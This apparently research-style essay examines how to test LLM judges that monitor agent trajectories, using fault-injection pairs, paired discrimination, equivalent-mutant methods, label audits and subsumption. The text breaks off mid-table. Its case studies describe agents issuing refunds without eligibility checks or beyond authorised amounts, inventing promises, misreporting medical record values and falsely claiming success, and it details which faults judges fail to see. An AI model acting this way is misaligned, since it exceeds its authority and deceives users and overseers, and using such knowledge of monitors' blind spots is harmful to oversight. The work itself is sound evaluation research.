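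To detect a fault, a judge needs to see both the faulty part and the evidence against it. In the wrong-total example, a judge that sees only the request and reply can read "210 euros" but has no prices to compare it with. A total of 290 euros would be easier to question, because the user's limit allows at most 240 for two nights.

### Paired discrimination

Recall, the share of faulty runs that a judge flags, doesn't show whether the faults caused the flags. Mohammadi therefore has the judge assess each faulty run and its parent separately, and subtracts the share of parents flagged from the share of faulty runs flagged. Ghafouri writes this paired discrimination as

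Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n

where n is the number of pairs, b₁₀ is the number in which the judge flags only the faulty run, and b₀₁ is the number in which it flags only the parent. Pairs in which it flags both or neither cancel out. If a judge flags 60 of 100 faulty runs and 45 of their parents, its recall is 60 per cent but Δ is only 0.15.

If a fault leaves the view unchanged, the judge receives the same input for both runs. It is therefore equally likely to flag each, and the expected value of Δ is zero. Chance may produce a small difference in a particular sample, but a more capable judge would do no better on average. This holds if the verdict depends only on the view. A judge that could also query the hotel's booking system might detect the fault.

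By the same argument, a judge that has to choose between two identical views has an expected accuracy of 50 per cent. If the benchmark contains many such pairs, a low score reflects the limits of the view more than the judge's ability.

Judges' flag rates vary between tasks and between agents, so a false-alarm rate measured on one agent's good runs may be wrong for another's. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, three judges assessed code changes by 35 agents, and their verdicts depended on which agent wrote the change, even when the task and test result were the same. Comparing each faulty run with its own parent largely avoids this problem.

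### A simulated support desk

Mohammadi's September 2026 study uses a simulated support desk with seven tools and six kinds of refund request. A fixed script handles every request correctly. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, checks eligibility, either issues the refund or escalates the case, and replies. The refund tool doesn't require the eligibility check, so an agent can issue a refund without it.

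The test set has 100 correct runs and 300 faulty, replayed runs, with 50 for each of six fault types. Two judges used the same model, Qwen2.5 14B. One received only the request and reply, with an instruction not to treat unseen steps as evidence of failure. The other received the full record, with instructions to check each step against the procedure.

| Fault | Reply changes? | Reply-only judge: recall | Reply-only judge: Δ | Step judge: recall | Step judge: Δ |
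|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Issues a refund without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds more than the authorised amount | No | 76% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stops before resolving the request | Yes | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
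| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |

The reply-only judge flagged about three quarters of the unauthorised refunds, but it flagged their parents just as often. The differences in recall between the first four faults come from the requests they occur in. The judge flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds and 10 of 17 correct refunds with a restocking fee, but none of the 50 correct runs that escalated an expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer order. An agent can skip the eligibility check or refund too much only when a refund is due, so these faults mostly occurred in runs the judge tended to flag anyway.

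When Mohammadi repeated the test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, recall on these four faults fell to between 20 and 26 per cent. The judge's input had not changed, and Δ was still zero.

Even when the faults are grouped by their effect on the outcome, flag rates don't show whether the judge detected them. The reply-only judge flagged 84 per cent of the faults that led to a wrong outcome and 45 per cent of the others. But 55 of its 105 flags in the first group were for runs with the same reply as their parents, so it could not have detected the fault in those runs. Paired discrimination was 0.39 for the first group and 0.05 for the second, and all of it came from early stops and invented promises.

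The step judge flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs. However, its instructions described the six fault types and gave some of the injected edits as examples, including one that replaced the policy lookup with a second order lookup. A judge without this help might do worse. With only 100 correct runs, the true false-alarm rate could also be as high as 3.6 per cent. At that rate, if one run in twenty were faulty, only about 55 per cent of the judge's flags would be right.

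The same judge missed 41 of the 50 invented promises, even though the instructions also covered unsupported claims. In one run, the reply said "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", but nothing in the record mentioned a subscription. The judge went through all six steps, found them correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. It caught a promise of a voucher all 8 times, but caught the other three invented sentences only once in 42 runs. In at least 11 of the misses, the judge mentioned the invented content in its explanation and accepted it. It had both the claim and the evidence but did not compare them properly.

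A majority vote over three attempts by this judge tripled the cost and didn't help. For 32 of the 42 invented promises the vote missed, none of the three attempts flagged the run.

A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Its recall was 99 per cent, but it also flagged every correct run, so Δ was −0.01. The F1 score, a common measure that combines precision and recall, does not show this problem. The small model scored 0.85, compared with 0.71 for the reply-only judge, but flagging every run would score 0.86 because three quarters of them were faulty. The small model did name the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, so it could often find a fault even though it could not recognise a correct run.

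The two 14B judges differed in both their view and their instructions. A later experiment tested the two differences separately, using all the parents, including 41 that Mohammadi had not tested before.

| View | Task | Δ, reply unchanged | Δ, reply changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Assess the reply | 0.00 | 0.46 | 23% |
| Request and reply | Check each step | −0.01 | 0.49 | 16% |
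| Full record | Assess the reply | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Full record | Check each step | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0% |

The −0.01 comes from one pair out of 200, in which the judge gave different verdicts on identical input. With the full record, the judge flagged every unauthorised refund whichever task it had, but it flagged only 6 of the 50 repeated lookups when told to assess just the reply. The judge could find only the faults its view revealed, and its instructions affected which of those it counted as faults.

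A rule may discriminate perfectly because the parent runs vary too little. The rule that requires the script's exact order of steps has a Δ of 1.00 for repeated lookups, but every correct run followed the same script. The rule also flagged 27 of the 47 real-agent runs. Of those 27, 25 escalated more than once and 17 escalated without an eligibility check. The written procedure requires that check before a refund but doesn't clearly require it before an escalation, so some of these runs may have differed from the script without breaking the procedure.

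### Errors in clinical orders

Ghafouri's study, from November 2026, has more varied parents. It builds on MedAgentBench, a set of 300 tasks that physicians wrote for agents working with simulated health records, and adds 15 medication tasks. Each of the 193 parents had to pass both the benchmark's grader and a stricter checker of individual steps. Two language-model agents produced 137 of them, and the other 56 are scripted, including 32 of the 34 with medication orders.

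The study injects eight types of fault, giving 416 faulty runs. Six open models judged every run: two versions of Qwen3, two of gpt-oss, Gemma 3 27B and its medical version, MedGemma 27B. They worked with four views and three sets of instructions, though not in every combination. These are the average results when the judges had to check each step:

| View | Δ, answer unchanged | Δ, answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
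|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The same, plus tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The same, plus the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Given only the task and final answer, the judges did no better when the fault changed the answer than when it didn't. They could read the changed answer but had nothing to check it against. Showing them the record system's responses raised Δ by 0.64 for misreported values and greatly reduced false alarms. Adding the agent's reasoning lowered Δ for misreported values by 0.18, perhaps because the reasoning can repeat the false value and make it look supported.

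The next table shows the average share of each fault type that the judges flagged when they used the fullest view and checked each step, along with the results of the two rule-based methods.

| Fault | Runs | Judges | Benchmark's grader | Step checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses another patient's record number | 60 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Multiplies or divides a dose by ten | 18 | 93% | 100% | 100% |
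| Keeps the number but changes the unit | 60 | 99% | 100% | 30% |
| Places or omits an order against the laboratory result | 60 | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Skips a required laboratory check | 38 | 95% | 0% | 100% |
| Misreports a value from the record | 60 | 49% | 100% | 70% |
| Reports an order that the agent never placed | 60 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Uses the code for a different test, drug or referral | 60 | 95% | 100% | 0% |

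The judges flagged 84 per cent of the faults, with a discrimination (Δ) of 0.75. Δ was between 0.83 and 0.93 for wrong patients, doses, units and codes, but no higher than 0.74 for the other four types, which include skipped checks. The 95 per cent recall on skipped checks is therefore misleading, because the judges must also have flagged at least a fifth of the corresponding parent runs.

Misreported values were the hardest faults for the judges, with a Δ of 0.45. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from judges that had called a faulty run safe. In nine of them, the judge identified the contradiction between the reported value and the record but did not treat it as a fault, as had happened with the invented subscription.

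The benchmark's grader accepted all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check and caught every other injected fault. It compares answers with a reference and applies rules to the orders, but an order can be correct even if the agent never looked up the result that justifies it. Skipping the check therefore doesn't lower a run's quality under the grader's criteria, though it is a fault under the step checker's.

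Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B had the highest overall Δ, at 0.81. The larger gpt-oss model flagged more faults than either (96 per cent) but also flagged 14 per cent of the parents, and its Δ was 0.77. Medical training didn't help MedGemma, which had a Δ of 0.73 and missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine.

Combining all six judges raised Δ only to about 0.85, because they tended to miss the same faults. Combining a majority of the judges with the step checker worked better, catching 97 per cent of the faults. The checker raised no false alarms on these parents because every parent had to pass it, but it could still raise them on other good runs.

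### Harmless edits as controls

Paired discrimination can also be high if a judge reacts to editing rather than to faults. Ghafouri tests for this with 60 harmless edits, such as reordered fields, and all 60 edited runs passed both the grader and the step checker. The judges' discrimination changed little on these controls, so a general reaction to small edits is unlikely to explain the main results.

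The evidence is limited because there are only 60 controls and their edits are slight. Even if a judge had reacted to none of them, its true reaction rate could be up to about 6 per cent. A judge that does not react to reordered fields might still react to a missing call or an unfamiliar name.

A stronger control would match the faulty edit in size and kind. To test how the Lyon judge reacts to a missing policy check, a builder could start with a parent run that read the policies of both hotels A and B before booking A. Deleting the check for A introduces a fault, while deleting the check for B does no harm if efficiency isn't graded. A judge that flags both deletions equally often is reacting to the missing check rather than the fault. Similarly, switching the whole booking to hotel B is a useful control for switching it to the non-refundable hotel C.

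Mohammadi's study has no such controls. A suitable control for the invented promises would add a true sentence of similar length to the reply. This would show whether the judge flagged the voucher promise because it was false or because it looked out of place.

### Stronger judges

Both studies used open models much weaker than the strongest of late 2026. Any judge would score zero on faults outside the view, but stronger models might do better on visible ones.

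*Time to REFLECT* tests stronger judges, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each of its 472 pairs contains a research agent's original run or report and a version into which a language model has inserted a fault. A judge scores the two versions separately and is correct only if the original scores higher. The best accuracy was 45.7 per cent for faults in reasoning, 54.5 per cent for faults in tool use and 47.5 per cent for faults in reports.

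These results look worse than they are, because a tie counts as an error. A judge that gave every run the same score would get 0 per cent, and Qwen3-32B did get 0 per cent on reasoning. The measure also doesn't subtract the pairs in which the edited version scores higher, so it isn't equivalent to Δ. Still, stronger models didn't always score higher. On reasoning, gpt-oss 120B, one of Ghafouri's judges, had the best score, while GPT-5.4 scored 37.1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 19.3 per cent.

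A fault can also be hard to find in a long record, even when the judge is shown it. When judges scored individual steps instead of whole runs, using written criteria, GPT-5.4's accuracy on process faults rose from 37.1 to 55.7 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1 to 55.4. But judges were better at recognising some faults, such as straying from the topic, when they saw the whole run or report.

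GPT-5 did fairly well on *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which simulates customer-service conversations in which some of the agent's instructions are wrong. It flagged 78 to 84 per cent of the violations these caused, depending on the industry. On compliant turns, it identified both the relevant guideline and the absence of a violation about 92 per cent of the time, so its false-alarm rate was at most about 8 per cent. Its detection rate was therefore at least about 70 percentage points higher than its false-alarm rate, although this isn't a comparison with matched parents.

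Some of the violations GPT-5 missed may not have been violations. Yang, Yao and colleagues kept a wrong instruction only if a language model failed to notice the resulting violation, and this selection also favours harmless changes. They guard against this by requiring the wrong instruction to be incompatible with the right one. For example, an instruction to offer only two options is compatible with a guideline that allows at most three, so following it is not a violation.

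Omissions are especially hard to detect when the judge has no list of what should be there. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared flawed clinical notes with clean versions, using eight judge designs. The flawed note scored lower in 79 to 94 per cent of comparisons when it contained added or altered information, but in only 50 to 63 per cent when something was missing (chance is 50 per cent). Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the consultation transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The support-desk judge's instructions listed the required steps, which may be why it caught every skipped eligibility check.

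Judges also give a lot of weight to confident wording when they assess agents' own failures. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), judges including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated failed runs as more likely to have failed when the agent admitted failure than when it falsely claimed success. Even with a full specification of the task, the judges couldn't reliably tell false claims of success from real successes.

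Letting a judge investigate for itself can help. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tests judges on long computer-use tasks and reports their balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on successful runs and on failed runs. GPT-5.5 scored 68.6 per cent when it answered directly and 80.9 per cent when it worked as an agent in Codex. This means it rejected a larger share of failed runs than of successful ones, by 37 percentage points when it answered directly and by 62 when it worked as an agent. The best open model scored 70.4 per cent, a difference of 41 points.

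*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* tests newer models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on agents' real output. It found no increase in wrongly accepted code changes when the judges also saw the agent's final message, so the effect of confident wording may not be universal. In a separate test on customer-service tasks, one judge reversed the ranking of two agents that were nine points apart on the benchmark's reward. The judge had penalised a procedural habit that does not affect the reward, and that penalty could be right if the criteria include procedure.

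## How can mislabelled pairs be found?

When judges keep getting a pair wrong, the perturbed trajectory may contain a subtle fault or no fault at all. Software testers have the same problem with every mutant that survives their tests. No algorithm can settle every case, so testers combine several partial methods, most of which have a counterpart for trajectories.

### Finding equivalent mutants in software

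In *Trivial Compiler Equivalence*, Papadakis, Jia and colleagues proposed a method that needs little computation, which is to compile the original program and the mutant and compare the machine code. An optimising compiler removes computations that have no effect, so if a mutation adds 1 to a variable that the program never reads again, both versions compile to the same code. Identical machine code guarantees that the mutant is equivalent, according to *Mutation Testing Optimisations using the Clang Front-end* (2022). The method misses some equivalent mutants because programs that do the same thing can compile to different machine code. It finds about 30 per cent of them, according to *Freeing Testers from Polluting Test Objectives* (2017).

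A constraint solver can find more mislabelled pairs. It treats the original program and the mutant as formulas and searches for an input on which their outputs differ. If it finds one, the tester gains a new test that kills the mutant. No such input exists for the function that returns the larger of two numbers when >= is changed to >, so that mutant is equivalent. *Mutation Testing of Simulink Cyber-Physical System Models* (2026) describes both approaches as options for industrial models. But a solver may run out of time on a complicated program.

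Language models offer a third approach. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* compares them with older methods on 1,650 Java mutants and 544 C mutants. It averages precision (the share of a method's verdicts that are right), recall and F1 across the two classes, equivalent and non-equivalent, so a method that always gave the same answer would have a recall of 50 per cent.

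| Method | Java: precision | Java: recall | Java: F1 | C: precision | C: recall | C: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best compiler comparison | 51% | 52% | 51% | 6% | 34% | 10% |
| Best conventional machine learning | 78% | 69% | 72% | 70% | 68% | 69% |
| GPT-4, prompted without examples | 67% | 54% | 54% | 55% | 51% | 19% |
| Best fine-tuned language model | 94% | 82% | 87% | 91% | 92% | 92% |

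The compiler's scores are very low because the study counts every pair that fails to compile as a wrong answer, so they aren't evidence that identical machine code is misleading. GPT-4 did little better than giving the same answer every time, but the study used a version from 2023. The fine-tuned models did much better, but they may do worse on unfamiliar code, because the study split the mutants at random and the models had trained on other mutants of the same few programs.

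Simple preparation can help more than a better model. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, used a language model to plant privacy faults in Android code, then asked it whether each mutant was equivalent to the original. They checked the answers for a sample of 381 mutants by hand. Precision was 79 per cent and recall 47 per cent when "unsure" counted as "equivalent". When they left out the unsure answers, precision was 97 per cent and recall 44 per cent. In 93 of the mutants, the only change was an added comment, often describing a bug that the code did not contain. When Foster and colleagues stripped new comments and removed identical copies automatically, precision rose to 95 per cent and recall to 96 per cent. They attribute this to the mutants rather than the model's skill, since most changes were either obviously harmful or obviously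 harmless.

### Six checks for edited trajectories

A benchmark builder can use similar checks to reject harmless edits. The table shows the results of applying six of them to three edits of the Lyon run. The criteria require the agent to make the necessary checks and reply truthfully. A good method rejects the two harmless edits, which switch to hotel B and reorder the fields, and keeps the edit that removes the policy check.

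| Method | Switch to hotel B | Missing policy check | Reordered fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a condition before editing | Rejects | Keeps | Rejects |
| Reduce both runs to a standard form | Keeps | Keeps | Rejects |
| Replay and compare the final states | Keeps | Rejects | Rejects |
| Test both runs against the written criteria | Rejects | Keeps | Rejects |
| Ask a panel of judges | Uncertain | Uncertain | Probably rejects |
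| Ask people | Rejects, if they can answer "no difference" | Keeps, if they notice it | Rejects |

**Conditions.** Many equivalent mutants follow simple patterns. *Equivalent mutant suppression in Java programs* (2025), a post from the University of Washington's PLSE research group, describes rules that recognise these patterns and stop the tool from creating the mutants. In the Lyon example, a similar rule would replace a hotel only if the new one breaks one of the user's conditions, which rules out the switch to B. Applying the rule takes very little computation per pair, but the record must contain the information needed to check each condition. If the user also wanted to be near the station and the tools returned no addresses, the record wouldn't show whether B was worse, and a cautious builder would skip the edit.

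**Standard form.** Converting both runs to a standard form is the closest counterpart to comparing machine code. A program sorts the fields in each call, writes all numbers in the same format, removes differences in layout, and rejects the pair if the two runs are then identical. *Bounded Loops* (2026) damages agents' work to test the programs that check it. In one case, an agent changed an invoice quantity from 50 to 50.0 and labelled this a fault, but the checker rightly accepted it. If the researchers had trusted the label, they would have "fixed" a checker that was working correctly.

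A trajectory can also contain something like Foster and colleagues' misleading comments. A language model might add a sentence about skipping the policy check to the agent's reasoning but leave the check itself in place. If the benchmark doesn't grade reasoning, the program can remove the reasoning from both runs before it compares them. But it must not remove anything the criteria cover. Merging repeated calls, for example, would hide a fault if the benchmark grades efficiency. The switch to B always shows up in this comparison because the hotel's name, the price and the total all differ.

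Replaying both runs and comparing the final states gets two of the three edits wrong. The method keeps a harmless edit because the bookings for A and B differ, and discards a real fault, the missing check, because it leads to the same booking. Comparing each booking with the user's request instead fixes the first error, since A and B are equally suitable, but still can't detect the missing check. This method is therefore best for benchmarks that grade only the outcome.

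Applying the **written criteria** gives the correct result for all three edits. The builder marks both runs against each criterion. A and B get the same marks, while the run without the policy check loses a mark. Marking the parent also exposes reversed pairs. For every negative, the builder can record which criterion it breaks, the step where this happens and the evidence. This record serves the same purpose as a solver's counterexample, and nobody could write one for the switch to B because it breaks no criterion. The method still fails if the criteria leave something out or are so strict that a sound run is marked as faulty.

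A panel of judges is less predictable. If three judges must each choose between A and B and do so at random, a majority picks the parent half the time, letting the mislabelled pair through, and all three pick it one time in eight. The judges may also all prefer the cheaper hotel, in which case the pair passes unanimously. Letting them score each run separately or declare a tie helps.

### What filtering by judges removes

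Builders often drop every pair that a panel of judges fails to rank in the expected order. This removes edits that left quality unchanged, but also real faults that the panel can't recognise.

Suppose 1,000 pairs include 800 with obvious faults, 150 with subtle faults and 50 of equal quality. Three judges independently rank each pair. Each judge ranks 95 per cent of the pairs with obvious faults correctly and 60 per cent of those with subtle faults, and picks the parent in half of the equal-quality pairs.

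| | Before filtering | Kept if a majority is right | Kept if all three are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious faults | 800 | 794 | 686 |
| Subtle faults | 150 | 97 | 32 |
| Equal quality | 50 | 25 | 6 |
| Share mislabelled | 5% | 2.7% | 0.9% |

Requiring all three judges to be right removes most of the bad labels, but also 118 of the 150 subtle faults. Losing those faults makes good judges harder to rank. If two judges catch every obvious fault, but one is right on 90 per cent of the subtle ones and the other on 70 per cent, their scores differ by 3 points before this strict filter and by only 0.9 points after it.

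Mislabelled pairs can reward the wrong judge. Before filtering, a judge that always picks the parent in equal-quality pairs scores 2.5 points higher than one that guesses. The strict filter cuts this advantage to 0.4 points. Filtering is therefore useful when a builder has no better way to remove bad labels, or needs clean training data more than difficult tests, but it is a poor choice for a benchmark that has to separate the strongest judges.

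Real judges also tend to miss the same faults. A fault that no panel member recognises disappears from the benchmark, so a later judge that could detect it would get no credit. *Bounded Loops* describes the extreme case, in which a tester discards every damaged item that a checker accepts. The checker then has a measured miss rate of zero, however bad it is. The study recommends not letting the system under test decide which items count. Using different models for the panel only partly follows this advice, because the models may miss the same faults.

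Items can also drop out by accident. At one point in that study, 84 of 233 test items went uncounted because the checkers wrongly reported that they couldn't run. The checkers seemed to make no mistakes on the rest. A builder should therefore report how many pairs each operator lost and why.

Unless some wrong labels got through the filter, GPT-5's results on the hard planning pairs that Wang and colleagues filtered show that filtering doesn't always leave easy pairs.

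A better solution is to give the panel more information than the judges being tested will have. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) did something similar with programs in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*. They showed language models a program and its basic tests and asked for a faulty version that would pass those tests. They then ran each version on a hidden set with at least 35 times as many tests. On two collections of programming problems, 88 and 79 per cent of the versions passed the basic tests but failed at least one hidden test, which proved they were faulty. Versions that passed both sets remained unresolved.

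For trajectories, the builder can tell the panel which step the rule changed and which criterion this should break, so the panel only has to confirm the fault rather than find it. A judge that would overlook the missing policy check may well recognise it when someone points it out. It would look for a broken condition in the switch to B and find none. However, judges may agree with whatever the builder suggests. The builder could measure how often this happens by mixing in harmless edits with equally confident descriptions.

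### How two tools validate their tests

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that tests language-model judges by editing the responses they score. Some edits change the layout, wording or length but keep the meaning, so the judge's score should stay the same. Others reverse the correct verdict. For agent transcripts, one language model plans the edits, another makes them, and a third can verify the result. A person can then accept, change or reject it.

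Human review was important for agent transcripts. Reviewers had to change 14 of the 16 transcripts that the tool had tried to make worse, mainly because the safety training of GPT-4o, the editing model, interfered with the edits. They changed only 2 of the 16 transcripts that the tool had tried to improve, and none of the edited single responses.

A filter might also remove correctly labelled pairs. Three of the four judges missed 2 of the 16 worsened transcripts, and Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5. The best panel of three also missed 2, so if the builders had used it as a filter, they would have discarded an eighth of the faults that people had checked and approved. With 16 transcripts, this is only a rough estimate.

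The evidence is mixed for Dev and colleagues' conclusion that changes in layout disturb judges more than changes in meaning. On student essays with grades from 1 to 6, the four judges averaged between 35 and 53 per cent accuracy after changes in layout. But they averaged only 37.5 per cent on exact copies, so layout can't explain most of the errors. The results on a set of harmful responses do fit the conclusion, with accuracy of 68 per cent for exact copies, 50 to 62 per cent after layout changes and 72 per cent after paraphrasing. On a third benchmark, paraphrasing disturbed the judges more than layout changes did. Each test used only a small number of texts.

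The Judge Reliability Harness applies the same edits whatever quality the judge is supposed to measure. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, point out that this can give the wrong expected result. Extra detail should lower a score for concision, for example, but may raise one for coverage. In their system, an AI agent reads the judge's instructions and writes suitable editing recipes. They then ask three questions about each test:

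- Does the recipe fit what the judge is supposed to measure?
- Did the edit carry out the recipe?
- Does the expected effect on the score apply to this particular text?

The comparison of the two tools covered judges of five qualities of text, including faithfulness and toxicity. Claude Opus 5 generated the tests for both tools, without human review, and a majority vote among three separate GPT-5.2 answers decided each question.

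| Share of tests that pass | SANE | Judge Reliability Harness |
|---|---|---|
| The recipe fits | 81.2% | 71.4% |
| The edit carries it out, if the recipe fits | 70.8% | 86.0% |
| The expected effect applies, if both of these hold | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| All three | 56.8% | 60.6% |

About two in five tests from either tool therefore failed at least one check. Most of SANE's failures came from edits that didn't do what the recipe required. Even good recipes often failed on some texts. Of the 77 SANE recipes that produced at least six valid tests out of ten, only 22 produced ten valid tests. No person checked GPT-5.2's decisions, so the true validity rates could be higher or lower.

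The third question should catch an equal-quality edit. If a recipe says to book a similar hotel, the switch to B follows it perfectly, but the run doesn't get worse. Nearly 99 per cent of SANE tests passed this question, but SANE's expectations can be quite loose. One example adds an insult to a neutral text and requires only that the toxicity score not fall by more than a small tolerance, so a tie would pass. A label in a reward benchmark is right only if one run is actually worse, so SANE's pass rate doesn't mean that 99 per cent of such labels would be right.

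SANE's faithfulness tests ranked 11 judge models in much the same order as a human-labelled benchmark did, with a rank correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.10 for the Judge Reliability Harness. This is some evidence that the tests are valid as a group for measuring faithfulness, but it can't show which individual tests are valid.

### How many pairs to audit

Human review is the most direct check on the labels, and a builder doesn't have to review every pair. If a share p of the pairs is mislabelled, the chance that a random sample of n contains no mislabelled pair is roughly

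(1 − p)ⁿ

If 2 per cent of all pairs are mislabelled, the chance that a random sample of 149 contains no wrong labels is 4.9 per cent. So if reviewers read 149 random pairs and find no wrong labels, the builder can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 2 per cent. If they find one, they need a larger sample to support the same claim.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Sample needed with no wrong labels | Sample needed with one wrong label |
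|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 2% | 149 | 236 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |

Even a good benchmark can fail this test. If 1 per cent of the labels are wrong, a sample of 149 has only a 22 per cent chance of containing none of them. The builder also has to choose the sample size in advance, because these figures don't apply if someone keeps reading until the result looks good. *Bounded Loops* uses a type of interval that remains valid whenever the reader stops, but on its data these intervals were about three times as wide.

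Reviewers should draw a separate sample for each operator, because a few bad operators can produce most of the wrong labels. Suppose rule-based edits produced 8 per cent of a benchmark's pairs. A random sample of 149 pairs would include only about 12 of these, and even if all 12 were correct, as many as 22 per cent of the rule-based labels could still be wrong. Auditing ten operators at the 2 per cent level takes 1,490 pairs, which may be too many, but the 5 per cent level takes only 590. If an operator produced fewer pairs than the sample requires, reviewers can read them all.

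Reviewers also need to be able to answer "no difference". If they have to choose between two equally good runs, they will pick the parent about half the time, and the audit will count this as a correct label. A sample of 149 pairs without any disagreements would then only show that fewer than 4 per cent of the pairs are of equal quality, and the builder would need 299 to lower that limit to 2 per cent. A larger sample can't correct for a preference that all the reviewers share, such as one for the cheaper hotel.

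A reviewer who overlooks a subtle fault will also answer "no difference", so the reviewer should be asked twice. First, the reviewer compares the runs without knowing what the rule changed. Then the builder reveals the edit and the criterion it is supposed to break, and asks whether it does. If a reviewer overlooks the missing policy check at first but confirms it on the second look, the pair is hard but correctly labelled. With the switch to B, the reviewer still finds no fault on the second look, so the pair should be removed.

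## Which negatives are hard, and which are redundant?

A benchmark can still mislead after its builder has removed every wrong label. Suppose 90 of its 100 negatives contain a wrong total that every judge catches, and the other ten lack a required check. A judge that never notices a missing check still scores 90 per cent. In mutation testing, testers call a mutant redundant if it adds nothing to the others, and they have a precise way of finding such mutants.

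### Subsumption

One mutant subsumes another if at least one test kills it and every such test also kills the other. An example is Parsai and Demeyer's function, which multiplies a by b through repeated addition, first reversing both signs if b is negative. One mutant does not reverse the sign of a, so it returns 6 for 2 × −3. Only tests with a negative b and a nonzero a can kill it. Another mutant subtracts a instead of adding it, so it returns the wrong result whenever a and b are both nonzero. Any test that kills the sign mutant therefore also kills the subtraction mutant, but the test 2 × 3 kills the subtraction mutant and not the sign mutant. A test that kills the sign mutant in fact kills all six of the function's killable mutants.

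This relation holds for every possible input. Kurtz, Ammann and colleagues (2014), in *Mutant Subsumption Graphs*, call it true subsumption and point out that testers would like to have it but can't compute it in general. Testers instead use dynamic subsumption, which depends on a particular set of tests. If T₁ and T₂ are the tests in that set that kill mutants m₁ and m₂, then m₁ dynamically subsumes m₂ when

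T₁ ≠ ∅ and T₁ ⊆ T₂

A subsumption graph shows all these relations at once. Mutants share a node if exactly the same tests kill them, and an arrow runs from each node to the nodes it subsumes. To build a minimal set, the tester leaves out mutants that no test kills, then takes one mutant from every node with no incoming arrow. Any subset of the tests that kills every mutant in the minimal set also kills every other mutant that the full set of tests can kill. *Establishing Theoretical Minimal Sets of Mutants* (Ammann, Delamaro and Offutt, 2014) showed how to find such a set efficiently.

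### How much redundancy inflates scores

In an example from Garg and colleagues, the call max(1, 2, 0) kills six of nine killable mutants, for a score of 67 per cent. A minimal set contains only three of the nine, and the call kills one of them, which lowers the score to 33 per cent.

The difference in size is much greater for real tools. Kurtz, Ammann and colleagues applied a tool with 78 operators to seven small C programs in *Analyzing the Validity of Selective Mutation with Dominator Mutants* (2016). On average, a program had about 4,040 killable mutants, of which 41 formed a minimal set. They also re-examined the five operators that Offutt and colleagues had found sufficient. Tests that killed all the mutants from these operators killed more than 90 per cent of the killable mutants in every program, but only 63 to 79 per cent of the minimal set.

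Kurtz and colleagues also tried almost 500,000 combinations of up to four mutation operators. Many did well on one program, but none did well on all seven. Editing rules for benchmarks will probably vary in a similar way, and those that expose weak judges on booking tasks may not expose them on refusals.

For a software tester, redundant mutants distort the score more than they add work. In a simulation, Kurtz and colleagues added 50 redundant mutants for every mutant in the minimal set, and the tester's work rose by only 20 per cent, because a single test kills many mutants. Equivalent mutants add more work, since the tester has to examine each one. Redundant negatives in a benchmark also add more work than redundant mutants do, because every judge has to read every pair.

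### Predicting which mutants matter

To find a minimal set, testers must first run the tests on all the mutants, which is the work they hoped to avoid. Garg and colleagues therefore trained a model, Cerebro, to predict from the surrounding code whether a mutant is subsuming, meaning that its node has no arrow pointing to it. They evaluated Cerebro on programs outside its training data.

| | 48 C programs | 10 Java projects |
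|---|---|---|
| Mutants that are subsuming | 10% | 27% |
| Precision: predicted mutants that really are subsuming | 93% | 76% |
| Recall: subsuming mutants that the model finds | 26% | 39% |
| Subsuming mutants killed by tests written for the predicted ones | 88% | 96% |
| The same for an equal number of randomly chosen mutants | 33% | 56% |

The model misses most of the subsuming mutants, yet the resulting tests kill nearly all of them, because a test written for one mutant often kills others too. (The shares in the top row are well above 1 per cent partly because Garg and colleagues count every mutant in a subsuming node, not just one.) *Where Does the Budget Go?* (2026), a later study of mutant selection, left out Cerebro's neural model because the model's input format didn't fit the study's data, so it provides no evidence for or against these results.

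A similar model for trajectories would save a builder from running many judges on every candidate edit. But its low recall would do more harm here, because a builder has no extra tests to make up for it. Any kind of fault the model missed would be absent from the benchmark.

### Judges in place of tests

No published study appears to have applied subsumption to judges, reward models or benchmark items. The obvious way to do this is to use judges in place of tests.

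One edit can subsume another only within a chosen group of judges. True subsumption would have to hold for every possible judge, which makes it of no use here. A judge can be any procedure that evaluates a trajectory, so for any two different edited trajectories, someone could write a judge that rejects one and accepts the other.

Suppose four judges assess five edits of the Lyon run on required checks, truthful replies and efficiency. Each judge gives consistent verdicts and may declare a tie.

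| Edit | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reply gives the wrong total | – | Kills | Kills | Kills |
| The policy check disappears | – | – | Kills | – |
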